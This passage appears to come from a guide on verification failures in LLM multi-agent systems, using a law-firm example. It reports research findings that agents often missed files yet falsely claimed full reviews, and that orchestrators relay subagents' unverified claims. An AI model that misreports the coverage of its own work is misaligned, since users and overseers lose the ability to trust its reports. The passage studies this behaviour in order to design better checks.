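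Faulty checks were therefore at least as common as missing ones, so adding a reviewer is not enough. At the law firm, a check is missing if nobody opens the contract, and faulty if a reviewer approves the letter because its arithmetic is right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

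*Think Locally, Explain Globally* found in its own analysis that verification was faulty in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The higher rates in failed runs are partly to be expected, because a run that ends with a wrong answer contains more wrong work for a checker to approve. Half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs also had faulty verification, so a good result is weak evidence that the checking worked.

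The MAST figures depend on the labeller. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* describes a set of 1,242 runs labelled by OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed well, but not perfectly, with human experts (a kappa of 0.77). A labeller without the missing document may overlook a false premise, as the firm's agents did.

Checking each agent's work separately is also not enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. In the client's case, the research and drafting agents each did their step correctly, but the premise they shared was wrong.

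### "I checked this" is also a claim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report what they have checked. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a scenario fit into each model's context. The researchers used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

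| What happened | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files but claimed to have read everything | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Claude Fable 5 covered every file most often, in 47% of its runs. When a review was incomplete, the final answer was misleading 80.4% of the time, because it either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% to 96% across the models.

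Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. The false claim gave the user no reason to look for the missed defects, though it didn't cause the misses.

In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs and six models, requiring the agent to use subagents increased coverage, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. This matters because an orchestrator may repeat a subagent's false report without knowing it is false. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

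Reading one clause is much easier than reviewing a whole folder, so the firm shouldn't expect two-thirds of its contract checks to be incomplete. The researchers measured coverage directly but used a language model to judge whether the final answers were misleading. Still, the results support the earlier rule that an agent's own report is not enough to mark a premise "checked".

### Choosing what to check

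A firm can't check everything, so it has to decide which checks are worth their cost. The earlier rule for questions compared the cost of asking with the expected loss and assumed that the answer would settle the matter. For other checks, the firm also needs the probability $d$ that the check will reveal an error if there is one. With the chance of error $p$, the hours of rework $L + nr$ and the cost $c$ defined as before, the expected saving is

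$$p\,d\,(L + nr) - c.$$

The table uses invented but plausible figures. As before, a wrong premise leads to eight hours of rework plus four hours for each of three later tasks, or 20 hours in total.

| Check | Chance of error | Chance of finding it | Cost in hours | Expected saving in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the contract to find the governing law | 25% | 95% | 0.25 | 4.50 |
| Have a second agent review the summary for the governing law | 25% | 0% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
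| Compare the breach date with delivery records | 5% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Have a program repeat the calculation | 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The second check takes little time, but that time is wasted because the check can't detect the wrong law. The first check saves less if it is done late. If somebody reads the contract only after the three later tasks are finished, the 12 hours spent on them are already lost, and the expected saving falls from 4.5 hours to 0.25 × 0.95 × 8 − 0.25, or about 1.65 hours.

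Hours of rework don't capture the loss of a whole claim, so the firm needs a fixed rule for actions that nobody can undo as well as the calculation:

1. Before the first handoff, list the premises that the planned work needs, including those that an agent might leave unstated. For a time limit, the firm can use the form with required premises described earlier.
2. For each premise, choose a check whose result would differ if the premise were false. If no such check is available, leave the premise marked "assumed".
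3. Do the checks with the largest expected savings first, before other agents build on the premises. Estimate the doubt from past files where possible, not from the agent's own report.
4. Before an action that can't be undone, require evidence for every necessary premise, whatever the expected saving. Check again for anything that may have changed, such as an amendment to the contract.
5. If the evidence is unavailable, hold the action, or give the answer under each possible law and ask for the contract.

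Reading the contract for 15 minutes on each of 100 enquiries takes 25 hours. If each assumption has a 25% chance of being wrong, the readings would find about 24 wrong assumptions and avoid 475 hours of rework. If the chance is 1%, they would find about one and avoid only 19 hours, so the firm would spend six more hours than it saved. It could then reasonably skip the reading for an internal fee estimate. For a letter about a deadline, however, those six hours would prevent one client in a hundred from relying on the wrong law.
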